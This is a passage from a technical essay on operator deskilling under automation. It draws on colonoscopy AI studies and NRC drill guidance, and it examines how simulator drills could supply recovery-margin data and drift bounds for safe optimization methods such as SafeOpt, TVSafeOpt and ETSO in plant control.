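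The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they performed without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31 percent lower in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

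There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so the decline may have had other causes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

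A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent at the start, 26.7 percent with the software and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software. After its removal, their rate was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

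The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The data for the experienced Norwegian doctors fit anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 percent rise, while the Polish data fit a fall of between 11 and 47 percent. A fall of 15 or 20 percent would fit both. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a drop in detection that affected only those.

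These studies concern the first part of recovering a plant, which is noticing that something is wrong. They suggest that a few months of routine assistance might weaken this ability even in experts, but they do not establish that it does. They do not estimate how long a person takes to regain control of a process after the automation fails.

### Simulator drills as measurements

Plant staff can collect their own data in simulator drills. The crew responds to a simulated pump failure at a chosen state $x$, and an observer times the recovery. Subtracting this time from the calculated time available gives a noisy reading of $h_t(x)$. Unlike SafeOpt's readings, these do not require the plant to be at $x$. Engineers can test the crew at $x = 5$ while the reactor runs at $x = 2$, and move the reactor to $x = 5$ only after the crew has shown that it can recover in time.

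The NRC's fire guidance already treats drills much this way. Before a plant relies on an operator action, at least one randomly selected crew should demonstrate it within the time available. For complex actions, the plant should repeat the demonstration periodically, partly to check that nothing has changed. If a crew fails a repeat, the plant has to correct the cause or find another way of staying safe.

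Drill times usually underestimate how long operators would take to respond to a real fault. In an announced drill, operators are already looking for a fault, so the measured time omits most of the time they would need to notice it. The NRC lists other delays that are hard to reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve handle or too many people in the way. SafeOpt's proof requires errors that average to zero, so engineers have to subtract a separate allowance for this bias.

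Suppose a crew has 14 minutes to recover the simulated reactor from $x = 3$ and does it in 8, so the measured margin is 6 minutes. Subtracting 2 minutes for variation between drills and 2 for what the drill leaves out puts the lower end of the margin at 2 minutes.

A drill also gives the crew practice, so it improves the performance it measures. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how crews that did not do the drill would perform. The NRC accepts that perhaps only one crew will demonstrate an action in each training cycle, and requires extra time to allow for the others. A crew may also become quick at handling the fault it rehearses but stay slow at all other faults. Bainbridge described how a remedy can make a problem worse, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend that idea to training and procedures in *The ironies of 'human factors'*.

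Drills cannot include faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge sensibly recommends training operators in general strategies for unfamiliar situations, but this does not give a recovery time that an algorithm could use. A margin based on drills covers the drilled faults and, at best, similar ones.

### The drift bound that drills could support

To certify states between drills, TVSafeOpt would need a drift bound, which here is the most the recovery margin can change in a week. Drills give a rough estimate of how fast a crew has slowed so far. If an unchanged crew's results vary between drills with a standard deviation of one minute, two equal results a year apart are still compatible with a slowdown of 2.8 minutes. Twelve monthly drills reduce this uncertainty to about 2 minutes a year, or a whole unit of $x$, and five crews would need 60 drills a year.

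Arthur (2025) found that after a period in which skills went unused, a little individual practice helped maintain a team's performance, but a little team practice did not help maintain individual performance. Operators could therefore save effort by practising alone between full drills, although only the full drills would measure the crew's speed.

Even many drills give only an average over the past, while TVSafeOpt needs a limit on the change in every future week. Gradual forgetting may stay within such a limit, but a change of staff does not. If a crew that takes 8 minutes to recover the plant hands over to one that takes 12, the margin falls by four minutes at once. A drift bound large enough to allow for this would leave hardly any state certified.

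We can avoid most of this problem by treating the crew as a measured condition, like the cooling water temperature in the contextual models. Each crew then has its own model and certified set, and the drift bound only has to cover how much that crew slows down. When people move between crews or a new operator joins, the affected crews repeat the drill before the old certificate is used again.

The bound also has to account for the practice operators lose as the optimizer reduces how often they intervene. If they intervene every month in the first year but only once in the third, the rate at which they slow down in the first year is weak evidence about the rate in the third. Managers can limit this loss by requiring regular practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or providing simulator practice if that is not feasible.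 A drift bound estimated under such a rule is valid only while the plant follows the rule, so a busy month without practice should count as a change in the plant.

### How the two methods for changing plants would transfer

With a bound for each crew, TVSafeOpt could treat the recovery margin as another safety function. If the bound is 0.1 minutes a week, a margin with a lower end of 2 minutes at $x = 3$ takes 20 weeks to fall to zero. TVSafeOpt keeps one week's drift in reserve, so it certifies that state for 19 weeks without another drill. The time available falls by 2 minutes per unit of $x$, and if unfamiliarity adds half a minute per unit, the Lipschitz constant is 2.5 minutes per unit. The drill at $x = 3$ then certifies states up to $x = 3.76$. If the bound were instead the rate at which Frank and Kluge's students slowed without a refresher, about 2.3 minutes a week for an 8-minute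 crew, the drill would certify no states.

This part of the method transfers well. As drills get older, the certified set shrinks towards $x = 0$, where the crew has the most time to recover the plant, even if nobody has detected that the crew has become slower. The optimizer therefore has to give up its most ambitious operating points first.

The certificate's probability transfers less well, because it would require a norm bound for a function that describes human behaviour, and there is no physical basis for choosing that bound. The drift bound must also hold in states where no crew has done a drill. In practice, engineers would be using TVSafeOpt to schedule drills and withdraw old permissions systematically, without the guarantee from its theorem.

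An event-triggered reset would not need the drift bound, but its alarm needs frequent readings. Suppose a crew has done four drills at the same state, averaging 8 minutes, again with a scatter of one minute. With a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, the threshold for the fifth drill is a deviation of about 5.5 minutes, so a crew that now took 12 minutes would not set off the alarm. ETSO's tighter threshold of about 2.3 minutes would usually catch the change. It would also give a false alarm in about 4 percent of drills with an unchanged crew, which is acceptable if a false alarm only leads to a second drill.

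The response to the alarm is a more serious problem. ETSO resets by handing the plant to a backup controller, and its proof assumes that this controller is always safe. If the backup is the crew, the alarm means that the crew has become unreliable, yet the reset puts that same crew in charge. The proof gives no guarantee in this case. The response has to work without relying on the crew's speed, for example by moving the plant to a state that leaves more time for recovery while it is still running normally, or by calling in a crew that has passed its drills.

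### Giving the crew more time

Engineers can also enlarge the recoverable region without a faster crew. If the reactor automatically stops its feed when the pump fails, giving the crew six more minutes, the time available becomes $26 - 2x$. A 12-minute crew could then recover the reactor up to $x = 7$, further than the 8-minute crew could without the automatic stop.

How much to automate depends on how quickly a fault develops. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she prefers to make it automatic. For failures that develop within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the plant should not be built. When failures develop this fast, even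 a perfectly trained crew has no recoverable region, so there is no reason to include one in the optimizer's model.
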